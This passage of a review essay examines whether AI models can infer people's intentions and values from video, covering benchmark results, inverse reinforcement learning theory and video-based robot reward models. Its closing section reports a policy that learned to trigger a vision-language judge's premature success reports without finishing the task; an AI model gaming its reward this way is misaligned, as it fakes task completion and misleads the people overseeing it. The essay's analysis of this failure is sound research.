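|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EscherVerse | Answer questions about actions, motion and viewpoint | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 57.3% | 90.6% | January 2026, since revised |
| EgoToM, goals | Choose the wearer's goal | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 86.9% | 88% | 2026 |
| EgoToM, beliefs | Choose what the wearer believes | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 46.7% | 72% | 2026 |
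| EgoToM, actions | Choose what the wearer will do next | GPT-4 Turbo | 42% | 78% | 2026 |
| IntentQA | Choose the reason for an action, or what came before or after it | IntentVLM | 85.2% | 78.5% | 2026 |
| CFG-Bench, overall goal | Explain what a series of actions was for | Gemini 3 Pro | 6.5 out of 10 | 9.5 out of 10 | 2025 |
| O-IN-Bench | Reply to a spoken request, or stay silent | Gemini 3.7 Flash | 59.6 out of 100 | No score | November 2026 |

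Most of these models are now old. Only O-IN-Bench includes a Gemini 4 model, and none of these papers tested GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2. Newer models would probably score higher on most rows, so the table is a better guide to which questions are hard than to how well models perform at the end of 2026.

### Seeing an action and working out its purpose

EscherVerse has 8,000 questions in six categories, one of which is about actions and the intentions behind them. Gu and colleagues tested 27 models. Eleven trained annotators each answered every question, scoring from 84.8% to 95.1%.

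The paper's results don't show that models have particular trouble with intentions, although its title suggests they do. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 69.5% on action and intent, its second-best category. It did much worse at predicting what would happen next or in a hypothetical case (54.2%) and at switching between viewpoints (54.4%). Action and intent was also GPT-5's second-best category. Gu and colleagues report people's scores only for the whole test, so the gap between models and people on intentions alone is unknown.

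The benchmark has some weaknesses as a test of visual understanding. A model wrote the questions and was instructed to avoid any that could be answered without the video, but such an instruction is a weaker safeguard than checking the questions themselves. Gemini 2.5 Pro also helped screen the questions, which may have raised its own score.

Its best feature is a set of 200 control questions. Each one tests whether a model can see something it needs to answer a harder question about the same clip, such as which object is present or what action is taking place. Six of the seven models got between 70.5% and 86.0% of the controls right, 32.5 to 50.5 points more than on the harder questions. The smallest model, Qwen3-VL-2B, got 40.5% of the controls and 38.0% of the harder questions right. It often failed to see what was there, while the larger models usually saw it and still got the harder question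 wrong.

This doesn't prove that the larger models failed to infer anything. Each control covers only one of the things a model needs to see, and an observer who spots both the woman and the can might still miss which way she is facing. Gu and colleagues' analysis of 300 errors from three models suggests that this sort of mistake is common:

| Kind of error | Share |
|---|---|
| Losing track of where or when something happened | 28.8% |
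| Confusing viewpoints | 23.7% |
| Predicting the physics wrongly | 14.2% |
| Failing to recognise something | 12.1% |
| Ambiguous question | 9.6% |
| Connecting an action with the wrong goal | 7.4% |
| Misformatted or unreadable answer | 4.1% |

Wrong goals make up a small share of the errors partly because most of the questions aren't about goals. But an observer who loses track of where things are will also misjudge what people want, so some of the errors in the first two rows could lead to mistakes about intentions. The raters labeled what was wrong with each answer but couldn't observe the cause.

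Gu and colleagues also tested whether training on intentions helps. They trained copies of a small model, Qwen3-VL-4B, on sets of 1,409 examples and tested them on new questions.

| Training examples | Change on intent questions | Change on motion questions |
|---|---|---|
| About intentions | +7.3 points | +1.4 points |
| About physical motion | +4.3 points | +6.0 points |
| Random mixture | +2.0 points | +4.1 points |

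They conclude that what a model trains on affects where it improves. The evidence for this is good on the motion questions but weak on the intent questions, where training on intentions beat training on motion by only 3.0 points, and the results for training on intentions had a standard deviation of 3.4 points across two runs. Training on motion also helped with the intent questions. Knowing what is physically possible may help a model judge what someone is trying to do, as it did for SIMPLE, though the model may also just have got used to the style of the questions. Training a larger model on all 35,963 examples raised its score on action and intent from 57.4% to 63.6%.

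### Goals, beliefs and next actions

On the EgoToM benchmark, models are close to people at identifying goals but far behind at inferring beliefs and predicting the next action. Qwen2.5-VL-7B chose the right goal 86.9% of the time, but the right belief only 35.6% of the time and the right next action 31.1% of the time. All seven models in the comparison did best on goals. Even people who watched only the last five seconds of a clip did better, scoring 89% on goals, 71% on beliefs and 77% on actions.

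The result for next actions is the most surprising, because people found these questions easier than the ones about beliefs, and knowing a person's goal should make it easier to predict what they will do. The objects in a scene often reveal a goal, but predicting the next step depends on following what has happened. A model could infer from the kettle and the mug that the wearer wants tea, yet fail to track whether she has already filled the kettle.

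Liu and colleagues tried to find out what was holding the models back by adjusting their internal signals as they answered. Their method, VisionToM, computes two corrections for some of a model's attention heads. For the first, they made tiny changes to the frames, chosen to make the model answer wrongly, and measured how each head's output differed between the original and altered videos. For the second, they left the video alone and compared the heads' outputs for right and wrong answers, then trained small networks to shift one towards the other. During the test, they added both to the heads that had responded most strongly:

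new output = old output + α × (video correction + reasoning correction)

where α sets the strength of the adjustment. The table shows the percentage of correct answers from LLaVA-Next-Video, an open model with 7 billion parameters.

| Correction | Goals | Beliefs | Next actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.5 | 38.9 | 24.0 |
| Random | 62.1 | 39.2 | 25.4 |
| Video only | 73.2 | 39.2 | 25.3 |
| Reasoning only | 72.6 | 45.3 | 29.0 |
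| Both | 74.5 | 45.3 | 29.7 |

The video correction improved the model's answers about goals by almost 12 points, but it improved answers about beliefs no more than a random correction did. So poor use of the video probably explains some of the mistakes about goals, while the mistakes about beliefs have more to do with inference. The two causes are hard to separate for goals, because the reasoning correction helped nearly as much as the video correction did, and using both added little.

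Liu and colleagues derived the reasoning correction from the right and wrong answers to 30% of EgoToM's own questions. If right answers tend to differ in style from wrong ones, the correction could have taught the model to notice that difference, which would have raised scores without improving its reasoning. Even with both corrections, the model remained 27 points behind people on beliefs and 48 points behind on next actions.

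### Choosing an answer and giving one

Models do much worse when they have to infer an intention without four or five options to choose from, as a robot in a kitchen would. Gemini 2.5 Flash chose the right goal for 86.0% of EgoToM's questions, but when it had to answer in its own words, only 20.2% of its answers about goals were both true and informative. Most of the others were true but too vague. Overall, 75.5% of its answers about goals were true and 35.3% were informative. It had the opposite problem with beliefs, where nearly all of its answers were informative but only 28.1% were true.

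CFG-Bench shows a similar contrast between formats. Given five options, Gemini 2.5 Pro identified the overall goal of a series of actions 89.3% of the time. When it answered in its own words, it averaged 6.2 out of 10, compared with 9.5 for people. These scores aren't directly comparable, partly because half of the mark out of ten is for detail, so a short correct answer loses points. However, Gemini's relative performance on different tasks can be compared across formats. Among the intention questions, its highest multiple-choice score, 96.1%, was on those asking how someone would have acted with a different goal. Without options, it averaged only 5.3 on these questions, well below its 6.2 on overall goals. The options seem to make these questions much easier, probably because a model can pick the one that fits the new goal without considering what happened in the clip.

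IntentQA is the one benchmark in the table where a model beat people, with IntentVLM scoring 85.2% against their 78.5%. IntentVLM works in two stages that resemble inverse planning. One model proposes candidate goals, and another picks the candidate that best fits the video. The 85.2% comes from the second stage alone, choosing among the five answers that IntentQA supplies for each question. The second model had trained on IntentQA's training questions, so it could have learned which kinds of answer the question writers preferred. Some of the human answers marked wrong may reflect doubtful official answers rather than mistakes.

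When no answers were supplied, the full two-stage system had to write its own. Rahimi and colleagues report that it improved on direct answering by about five points, but only over models they had also trained on IntentQA. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL that they had not trained on IntentQA beat it on all four measures of similarity to the test set's official answers, scoring 41.0 to IntentVLM's 34.7 on one of them. These measures penalise good answers that use unexpected words, so they are a rough guide, but they give no reason to think that IntentVLM understands intentions better than people do.

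### What the text gives away

A version of GPT that never saw the videos scored 51.6% on IntentQA, where random guessing would score 20%. A specialised video model trained on IntentQA scored 57.6%. So a model can score moderately well on questions about intentions while getting very little from the video and relying on the accompanying text.

*MultivationBench* (Chung, Chan and colleagues, 2026) reports an even smaller benefit from pictures. Models answer questions about what motivates the characters in 1,000 stories told through still images and text. In one story, Debbie reaches for her phone at a formal dinner. She seems curious until a later image shows family photographs on the screen, which make it likely that she is lonely. Some questions have more than one right answer, so the researchers use the F1 score, which gives partial credit when a model's choices overlap with the right ones.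 Grok 4.1 Fast scored 55.0 with text and images, 54.0 with text alone and 37.0 with images alone, while people averaged about 79.

For the text-only version, the researchers added captions to the story that described much of what the pictures showed, so Grok's result does not show that it ignored the pictures. The images also helped some models more than their F1 scores reflect. Without them, Gemini 3 Flash's F1 fell only from 53.7 to 49.2, but the share of questions on which it chose exactly the right set of motives fell from 35.7% to 13.6%. The text was enough to suggest plausible motives, and the images helped rule some of them out. Because these are still images, the results do not show whether models can use the way a person moves to infer intentions.

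Chung and colleagues also report that no model got every question right in more than 0.8% of stories. That sounds damning, but the average story has 16 questions. People chose exactly the right set of motives on about 68% of questions. If their mistakes were independent, they would get all 16 right only

0.68¹⁶ ≈ 0.2%

of the time. The differences between motives are more informative. Averaged across models, F1 was between 50 and 60 for eating, safety and romance, but only between 20 and 30 for independence, status and self-actualisation. The second group is closer to what people value across situations, and one scene seldom makes such motives obvious.

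Chakraborty, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Not Another Text Benchmark*, asked models what happened before or after a given action in a video. In one version, the answer options were short sequences of frames instead of text. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 73.9% with written options and 30.0% with visual ones, where guessing would score 25%. Making the wrong written answers harder to rule out lowered its score only to 71.5%. The researchers found that its reasoning often described the events correctly but matched them to the wrong sequence of frames.

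This is partly because the visual version is hard even for people, who scored only 44% on it. Without a human score for the written version, we can't tell how much of Gemini's drop is due to weak vision. The questions were also about the order of events, not the reasons for them. Still, a model that identifies intentions well from a list of sentences may be much worse at picking out the footage that shows those intentions.

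### Requests on a video call

O-IN-Bench tests whether an assistant on a video call can tell if someone wants its help and, if so, what help they want. In one of its 1,000 generated videos, a student has a wet watercolour on a tilted board. The teacher says to keep the board tilted and watch the paint flow, another student remarks that it is raining, and the first student asks what to do next. The assistant should realise that the question is for it, ignore the remark about the rain, and give advice that keeps the board tilted.

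A language model, GPT-6 Luna, marks each reply. To pass on intent, a reply has to address the right person and request in a suitable way. To pass on content, it has to fit the scene and meet the person's requirements. Advice about the painting has to follow the aim of the lesson and ignore the rain to pass on intent, and it has to keep the board tilted and the flowing paint visible to pass on content. Gemini 3.7 Flash, the best of 30 models and settings, passed 74.4% of the intent judgments and 42.6% of the content judgments. Even if every reply that passed on content had also passed on intent, only

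42.6 ÷ 74.4 ≈ 57%

of the replies that addressed the right request would have met the person's needs.

O-IN-Bench, one of the few benchmarks with matched clips, has 147 pairs of videos that share a scene and a request but differ in one detail that calls for a different response. The five best models got both videos right in 19.5% of the pairs. Xin and colleagues calculate that the figure would be 19.0% if success on one video were independent of success on the other. A model that understood the scene should tend to get both right, but these models seem to have treated the two videos as separate problems.

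In some pairs, one video calls for a reply and the other for silence. The five best models usually noticed when the difference was that the person had withdrawn the request, making the same choice for both videos in only 8.4% of those pairs. But they made the same choice in 71.1% of pairs where the difference was that the person was talking to someone else in the room, mostly because they answered speech that wasn't meant for them. Gemini 4 Argon did much better on these pairs than Gemini 3.7 Flash, making the same choice in 27.8% of them compared with 88.9%. Judging by the percentages, there were only 18 such pairs, but the difference is too large to be chance. Overall, though, Gemini 4 Argon scored slightly lower, at 58.2.

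The strongest models seem to fail mainly because they misjudge what the person needs, not because they mishear the request. Adding the request in writing raised the scores of 27 of the 30 models and settings, but the strongest ones changed little. Models scored lowest on scenes where a reply had to suit several people at once, with none above 25.9. Without a human score, it is hard to say how many of the failures reflect debatable marking. The scripted, generated videos may also differ from real calls.

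### Failed attempts and accidents

A model that infers intentions from outcomes would misread both the woman in the kitchen clip, who fails to get what she wants, and someone who accidentally knocks a cup off a table. The Oops! dataset, which Dave Epstein, Boyuan Chen and Carl Vondrick introduced in 2020, collects online videos of people falling, spilling things and otherwise failing, and marks the moment when the action stops going as intended. Detecting that moment is useful, but a model could do it by detecting a sudden movement, without identifying what the person was trying to do.

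Part of CFG-Bench comes closer to testing this by having models judge whether an action is going as expected, or whether the person is stuck, has failed or has been interrupted. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest among the models, with 5.7 out of 10, compared with 8.9 for people. On multiple-choice questions, it was right 84.5% of the time. Across the benchmark, Liu and colleagues found that models tended to praise any action that ended well and overlook problems along the way. Models also sometimes treated a task as finished because a hand had let go of an object, when the person was only adjusting their grip.

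A score for monitoring actions doesn't separately measure how well a model recognizes failures, since many of the actions go smoothly. Rahimi and colleagues avoid the issue in IntentVLM by assuming that the people observed aren't deceptive and aren't pursuing goals they can't achieve, which lets them treat goals and intentions as the same thing. That simplifies training, but it leaves out feints, pretending and attempts that can't succeed, such as reaching for something on a shelf that is too high.

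Meltzoff's experiment with toddlers would be a good basis for a stricter test. One video could show a person trying and failing to pull the dumbbell apart, and another could show her handling it without trying to. Researchers would then ask the model what she wanted in each video, without giving it answer options. 18-month-old toddlers can tell these cases apart, but existing benchmarks don't establish whether leading models can.

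### Unfamiliar cultures

A grasp of intentions should also hold in unfamiliar scenes, such as those from cultures that a model's training data covers poorly. Al Nazi, Shahariar and colleagues (2025), in *Are Vision Language Models Cross-Cultural Theory of Mind Reasoners?*, wrote 5,095 multiple-choice questions about 394 still pictures, many of them showing rituals, traditional dress or social gatherings. The best of ten open models answered 93.9% correctly, but on questions about false beliefs, the models' scores ranged from 19.2% to 83.0%.

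The high score is weaker evidence than it looks. More than half of the pictures (221) came from a general collection of emotional scenes, not from the two collections about particular cultures. The questions often explain the relevant customs, so the model doesn't need to know them. Al Nazi and colleagues also suspect that models tended to choose the kindest description of what people were doing, which would often be right in a picture of a wedding or a festival. A high average can also hide poor results for particular cultures.

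Older results suggest this is a real risk. Al Nazi and colleagues cite a benchmark on which GPT-4V's accuracy ranged from 43% to 72% across 11 countries. Its questions were about food, clothing and customs, and today's models know far more than GPT-4V did. But a model that doesn't recognise a ritual can hardly know why someone is taking part in it. A stronger test would show the same gesture in two places where it means different things, such as a nod that means yes in one country and no in another.

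### Searching for mistakes

The hardest requirement for a robust grasp of intentions is that it hold up when someone deliberately looks for inputs that cause mistakes. None of these benchmarks is designed to test this, but VisionToM's method provides some evidence. Liu and colleagues made its altered videos with a program that adjusted the frames 300 times, each time to make the right answer less likely, without changing any color value by more than 16 on a scale of 255. On these videos, LLaVA-Next-Video's accuracy fell from 61.5% to 29.1% on EgoToM's goal questions and from 38.9% to 22.2% on its belief questions. Random noise changed the frames far more but lowered accuracy on the goal questions only to 47.0%.

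The program needed access to the model's internal workings, and the model is small and old. A household robot couldn't edit its camera frames this way, but it could search for actions that score well. Accuracy on ordinary clips, or even on noisy ones, is weak evidence of how a model will do on clips selected because it gets them wrong.

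## Why observed behaviour does not settle what people value

Even if engineers fixed every weakness these benchmarks reveal, so that a model could correctly name the goal of every action in any clip, those goals would not settle what people value. The model could identify that the woman in the kitchen wants the can, and that a man at a canteen counter is reaching for the salad and not the cake beside it. It could not tell from this how much he cares about salad, or whether he would approve of his choice if he thought about it. To find out, it would have to infer what explains many such choices.

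The standard method for inferring what people value from their behaviour is inverse reinforcement learning, which searches for a reward function that explains what someone did. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell set out the problem in 2000, in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. Far too many reward functions fit the same behaviour. A reward of zero for everything fits any behaviour, because no alternative would earn more. Ng and Russell suggested choosing a reward function that makes the observed behaviour beat the alternatives by a wide margin, which produces an answer but is only a rule of thumb.

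### Salad or cake

Suppose the man picks salad over cake on 8 days out of 10. Since he isn't perfectly consistent, an observer needs a rule for how his preferences lead to his choices. A common one is

P(salad) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−βΔ))

where Δ is how much more he values salad than cake, and β is how reliably he acts on that difference. For P to equal 0.8, exp(−βΔ) has to be 0.25, so

βΔ = ln 4 ≈ 1.39

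His choices fix this product and nothing else. At least three explanations fit equally well:

| β | Δ | What he would be like |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.39 | He values salad more and acts on it fairly reliably |
| 2 | 0.69 | He values salad only half as much more, but acts on it more reliably |
| −1 | −1.39 | He values cake more and tends to choose against it |

Watching another thousand lunches would make the figure of 1.39 more precise and leave the three explanations tied.

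β works like a unit of measurement, so whether it is 1 or 2 doesn't change the relative sizes of one person's preferences. If he also picks salad over soup on 6 days out of 10, βΔ for that pair is about 0.41. Salad's lead over cake is then about 3.4 times its lead over soup, for any positive, constant β. The unit does matter when an observer compares people. A woman who picks salad on 6 days out of 10 may care less about lunch than he does, or she may care more and choose in a hurry. An assistant ordering one meal for both of them would need to know which.

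Hardly anyone sets out to get what they like least, but people often do things they think they shouldn't, so a negative β can describe real behaviour. If Δ measures what someone would endorse on reflection, a man who eats cake most days while wishing he ate salad has a negative β for that choice. An observer who wants to learn people's values, and not just their momentary desires, therefore can't assume that β is positive.

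### Any values can fit any behaviour

The same problem arises even if we observe a person's whole life, as Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. The paper models a person as a reward function and a "planner", which turns the reward function into actions and contains all the person's biases and mistakes. Any behaviour is compatible with any reward function, because the planner could ignore the reward function and always produce the observed behaviour.

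Armstrong and Mindermann consider an observer that already knows what a person would do in every possible situation, which is more than any video model could learn. Even this observer couldn't work out the person's values without further assumptions. It also couldn't find a safe way to act on the person's behalf, because whatever it did, the loss under some reward function would be at least half the worst possible.

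Scientists routinely face something similar, since infinitely many curves pass through the same set of points, and they deal with it by preferring simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this doesn't work here. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the reward function and the planner together. Since the two together generate the behaviour, this program can't be much shorter than one that only describes the behaviour. Some absurd explanations come very close to that minimum:

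- The person values nothing and just happens to behave this way.
- The person values doing exactly what they do, and always does what they value most.
- The person values doing anything else, and always does what they value least.

Each of these explanations takes only a description of the behaviour and a few lines of code. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) shows how to construct a similarly empty one by setting the reward for each action to the logarithm of how often the person takes it. This reward fits the behaviour perfectly, but it would imply that a man who crosses a wet car park to reach the canteen values crossing wet car parks.

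A believable explanation takes a longer program because it has to specify where people go wrong and by how much. Armstrong and Mindermann cite an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect was apparently larger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of someone's values and biases would need to include such details. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that believable explanations take longer programs, but they don't prove it and label it a conjecture.

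The result about opposite values doesn't depend on the conjecture. If we reverse all the values in any believable explanation and add an instruction for the planner to reverse them back, the program gets barely any longer and the behaviour stays the same. So even if the believable explanation were the simplest of all, one with the opposite values would be almost as simple.

Opposite values can also explain the same action in ordinary situations. In one of Armstrong and Mindermann's examples, Alice is playing poker against Bob and calls with a very strong hand. She may want the money and judge from the cards that she will win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing, and judge from his confidence that his hand is even better. A model could track every card and movement and still be unable to infer her motive.

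The theorem proves that inferring values from behaviour requires some assumptions beyond simplicity, but not that those assumptions are hard to find. The obstacle is less serious in practice, because anyone who tries to infer values already knows something about people.

### Small mistakes about how people decide

The obvious assumption is that people are roughly rational. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) work out what an observer can learn if that assumption is right, and what happens if it is slightly wrong.

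Suppose first that people choose exactly as the salad formula predicts, extended to sequences of choices, and that the observer knows the details. Many reward functions still fit their behaviour, but they all rank the available courses of action the same way. The ambiguity is therefore harmless as long as the surroundings stay the same.

The guarantee no longer holds if the surroundings change. Suppose the canteen always puts salad on the left counter and cake on the right. "He values salad" and "he values whatever is on the left" predict the same behaviour until someone swaps the counters. Woodward resolved the same ambiguity by swapping the infants' toys. Skalse and Abate prove that after any change in what actions lead to, however small, the reward functions that fitted the old behaviour include some that differ from each other as much as any two reward functions can. This is a worst-case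 result, and a sensible learner would guess that he values salad and usually be right.

The observer may also be wrong about how people choose. A mistaken β does not distort the ranking if the true β is positive. But even tiny mistakes about what people's actions lead to, or about how much they discount the future, can ruin the inference.

Discounting shows how this can happen. Let γ be the weight that someone gives to a reward one step later, compared with the same reward now. Take any reward function, add a bonus of γh for arriving somewhere, and subtract h when the person leaves on the next step. At the moment of arrival, that later charge counts for γh, so the two cancel and the behaviour stays the same, however large h is. But if the person's γ is 0.99 and the observer assumes 0.98, each visit leaves a difference of

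(0.99 − 0.98) × h

If h is 1,000, the difference is 10, which would swamp a preference for salad worth 1.39.

Nobody knows another person's γ to two decimal places. People may not have a fixed γ, since psychologists find that they discount short delays more steeply than long ones. The observer can't easily estimate it from the same behaviour either. With ten situations and two possible actions in each, behaviour supplies ten independent probabilities, but the person's rewards, beliefs and discounting involve about 200 unknown numbers, by the kind of count that Rawat and Rust use.

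Skalse and Abate also prove that small errors in the observed behaviour can lead to large errors in the inferred rewards. This result is less worrying because the proof relies on people who are almost indifferent to everything, and Skalse and Abate acknowledge that such people are probably rare. Their theorems establish which errors an observer can't rule out, but not how large the errors usually are.

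Inverse reinforcement learning works well in favourable conditions. Rawat and Rust describe a project that inferred travellers' route preferences from 110 million Google Maps trips and improved route quality by 16 to 24%. Travellers' aims on a journey are fairly narrow, and the system applied what it learned to the same kind of roads. A household assistant would face a much wider range of aims and would often have to act in situations unlike those in its training videos.

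### Watching people in more situations

Swapping the counters would show whether someone is choosing the salad or the left counter. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) proves that an observer who can freely choose the surroundings needs only a small number of such experiments to recover the reward function as fully as theory allows. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) shows that two sufficiently different environments can be enough if people choose in roughly the way the salad formula describes.

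This is the most encouraging theoretical result for learning values from video, because video shows people in more situations than any laboratory could arrange. But most footage doesn't follow one person through different situations, so a model would have to combine clips of different people. That helps only if the model can assume that they want the same things or work out how their wants differ. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) also proves that in some cases no number of people is enough, because nobody can control certain parts of the situation.

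Observing people in more varied settings also can't show how rational they are. A person with a β of 1 behaves identically in every setting to a person with the opposite values and a β of −1, who tends to act against those values. The positive results all assume that the observer already knows how people turn values into actions.

### Assumptions that people share

People infer each other's preferences every day and often agree about them, even though the theorem applies to people too. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about which desires are likely and what counts as a reasonable decision. They call these "normative assumptions" and think the way forward is to find a small set of them. Infants' expectation that people work harder for what they want more may be an early example of such an assumption.

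Engineers could build in such assumptions, or train a model on people's judgements of one another, much as Garcia and Isik trained encoders on people's judgements of social scenes. Either approach largely answers the theorem as an objection to value learning in general. But neither shows that a model could learn values purely by watching, because the assumptions would come from outside the footage.

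People do not always agree on why someone acted as they did. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a study in which Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour. Even when people agree on an explanation, they may all be wrong.

More accurate assumptions about people's biases seem to help. Skalse and Abate report that Chan, Critch and Dragan found large errors when an observer had the wrong model of these biases, and smaller errors as the model improved. In *Human irrationality* (2021), Chan and colleagues give a case where a bias is informative. A rational person would move away from a hole whichever of two rewards they preferred, so their choice doesn't reveal their preference. An optimist would take the risk and head for the larger reward, which shows which one they prefer.

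The observer has to know that the person is an optimist to benefit from this. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019) tried to learn people's biases from data. According to Skalse and Abate, it concluded that this approach faces significant practical challenges.

### Asking people, and reading what they regret

An observer could also ask the man what he prefers. If he says salad, a β of −1 becomes much less likely. His answer is also behaviour, so the theorem still applies, and the observer has to assume that people usually know what they value and report it honestly. But that assumption is much easier to defend than a complete theory of how people make decisions.

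Language is particularly useful alongside demonstrations. In *Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues, 2025), a robot arm has to carry a coffee mug past a table, a laptop and a person. A demonstration with a curved path could mean that the robot should avoid the laptop, stay close to the person, or move in curves. The instruction "Stay away" is just as ambiguous, because it leaves out what to avoid. A language model compares the demonstration with the shortest path, infers that the instruction probably refers to the laptop, and lists which measurements of the scene matter. Training then penalises the reward function if its output changes when any of the other measurements change.

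This method did up to 15% better than earlier ones that combine language with inverse reinforcement learning, using up to 4.7 times less data. In simulation, though, the possible preferences were combinations of five features that the researchers chose in advance, such as distance from the laptop and the angle of the mug. A preference about how to carry a mug is also very different from a value.

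Answers to broader questions are less dependable. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people describe their own values differently depending on the order of the questions. *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) argues that in new situations people rarely have preferences ready to report, and form them by thinking it through. If so, a conversation that helps someone weigh the options should produce better evidence than a quick question, though it could also steer their answer.

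People often write down their judgements without being asked. If a man writes that he ate cake every day one winter and wishes he hadn't, we learn that he doesn't endorse what he chose, which a record of his meals could not show. The reasons people give are nearly as useful. If he writes that he eats salad because his doctor told him to, he probably values his health more than the salad, and would switch if the doctor changed her advice.

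These statements need interpretation as well. People give flattering reasons for what they did, and may regret a sensible decision because it turned out badly. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) defines "reflective endorsement" as how far a person still supports a course of events when they look back on it with their later preferences. The answer therefore depends on when they are asked. The man might defend his cake at 30, regret it at 50 and defend it again at 80, and the definition doesn't determine at which age he judges his values best.

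### What video leaves out

All the results so far assume that the observer sees a fair sample of what people do. Online video isn't a fair sample, because people decide what to film and what to post. Suppose someone films all the man's lunches and posts 5% of those with salad but 30% of those with cake, because cake makes a better video. Out of 100 lunches, viewers would see 4 with salad and 6 with cake. An observer who applied the formula to these clips would get

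βΔ = ln(4 ÷ 6) ≈ −0.41

and conclude that he prefers cake, even with a correct model of how he chooses. More clips wouldn't fix the mistake. Someone who knew the two posting rates could correct for them, but the clips don't reveal how many lunches went unposted.

A clip may also fail to show what else the person could have done. If the canteen had run out of cake on six of the eight salad days, the man had a choice on only four days and chose each twice, so his lunches are no evidence that he prefers either. Price, allergies and rules can also remove options without the clip showing it. Skalse and Abate describe work by Freedman, Shah and Dragan which found that mistakes about the available options can sometimes be catastrophic for inferring rewards.

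Editing hides how much effort people put into getting something, which is a clue to how much they want it. An editor may cut 20 minutes of searching down to a few seconds. A recipe video usually leaves out the failed first attempt and the trip to the shop, so the goal looks easier to achieve than it was.

People also perform for the camera. A cooking presenter who tastes a dish and smiles may mainly want to please her audience. A model that identified every goal correctly would recognise this and learn something about what audiences like, but little about what she likes to eat. Footage from wearable cameras avoids much of the editing and some of the performance, although the wearers know they are recording.

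Some values hardly appear on video because people express them by not doing things. A vegetarian can cook for years without visibly refusing meat, and someone keeping a secret looks the same as someone who has none.

### Doing something and endorsing it

Economists call the preferences that people express in words "stated" and those that their choices imply "revealed". The two often differ, and neither is a fully reliable guide to what someone values. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) explains that stated preferences tend to reflect ideals, intentions and a wish to make a good impression, while revealed preferences reflect the trade-offs and constraints of a particular situation. For example, a tired parent's decision to give the children crisps for dinner reflects the constraints of that evening, and perhaps shows little about how the parent wants to raise them.

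Social media is a well-documented example. *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026) surveyed young adults in the United States and had participants design news feeds for imagined people, guided by stated values. The study concludes that ranking posts by stated preferences could usefully complement the usual ranking by engagement, which is based on what users click and watch. Participants' comments suggested that platforms keep ranking by engagement because it suits them, not because it reflects what users value. Those comments are weak evidence about the companies' motives, but they indicate that users don't see their own clicks as a statement of their values.

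The people in a video may not endorse what they are doing, and the site hosting it may have promoted it because it held viewers' attention, whether or not they were glad they watched it. A model trained on such videos could become very good at predicting what people do and watch without learning what they would endorse.

Video with sound can narrow the gap. Suppose the man in the canteen tells a friend, while eating a slice of cake, that he's trying to give it up. An encoder like V-JEPA 2, which learns only from the frames, would capture only the eating. A model that also processed the speech would have both pieces of evidence, but it would still have to work out whether he was failing to live up to his values or only saying what his friend wanted to hear.

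## Whether a learned model of intentions can guide what an AI does

Even if a model could infer from the video frames alone that the woman in the kitchen wants the can, that inference would not by itself make a robot act. Engineers would have to turn the model's judgements into a signal that can train the robot. The robot would then have to act on its representation of her wishes, including when it is busy with another task.

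### Scoring progress from video

A reward model takes a clip and an instruction, such as "open the middle drawer", and scores how well the clip fulfils the instruction. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the robot's policy, the network that chooses its movements, so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more frequent. If this worked well, nobody would have to write a separate reward function for every chore.

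Many reward models estimate progress on a task, from 0 at the start to 1 at the end. Labelling frames by hand is slow, so researchers often take successful demonstrations and score each frame by elapsed time, so that a frame 60% of the way through gets 0.6. *RoboStep* (Zhang, Yi and colleagues, 2026) points out that this teaches a model to confuse progress with elapsed time. The model learns little about robots that get stuck, drop things or start again.

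RoboStep gives the vision-language model an easier job. GPT-5.5 first splits a task into steps and writes a reward formula for each. A smaller model, Qwen3.5-9B, then looks at images and decides only whether the current step is finished. Leaving out some safety terms, the robot's reward at each moment is

reward = progress within the current step + a bonus if the judge confirms that the step is finished

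Zhang and colleagues trained policies from scratch on 75 simulated tasks, changing only the reward.

| Reward used in training | Average success |
|---|---|
| The benchmarks' own hand-written rewards | 67.0% |
| RoboStep, with fixed rules checking the steps | 58.8% |
| RoboStep, with a vision-language model checking the steps | 49.0% |
| Five visual progress models | 4.4% to 11.8% |
| A bonus for each finished step and nothing else | 11.8% |
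| A reward for finishing the whole task and nothing else | 8.8% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that vision-language models are better at checking steps than at estimating overall progress. That may be true, but their comparison gave RoboStep an advantage. The progress models worked from images, while the first part of RoboStep's reward used information from the simulator, such as the positions of objects. That part seems to have been essential, because a bonus for finished steps alone did no better than the best progress model. Zhang and colleagues also ran the rival models themselves, and the developers of those models might have got better results from them.

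The vision-language model was most useful where rules are hard to write. It beat the fixed rules on tasks with liquids (51.9% against 39.5%) and with soft materials such as cloth (31.5% against 27.0%). People can easily see when someone has finished folding a towel, but it's hard to define "folded" in terms of the positions of points on the cloth.

Developers can also use scores to choose which recordings a robot should learn from. *Large Reward Models* (2026) describes a test with 60 real attempts at each of four tasks, in which the robot retrained mainly on the attempts that scored well. When an off-the-shelf Qwen3-VL scored the attempts, the robot got better at putting a toy giraffe in a bowl and pulling a tissue from a box, but its success rate fell by 11.6 points for stacking a can on a cube and by 28.4 points for opening a drawer.

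### Training against the score

Optimisation makes a judge's mistakes more harmful, because the policy learns to produce whatever the judge overrates. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026) trained a policy on an assembly task using only scores from a vision-language model acting as the judge. The scores rose during training, but the policy never completed the task. The judge often reported success too early, and the policy learned to trigger those reports.

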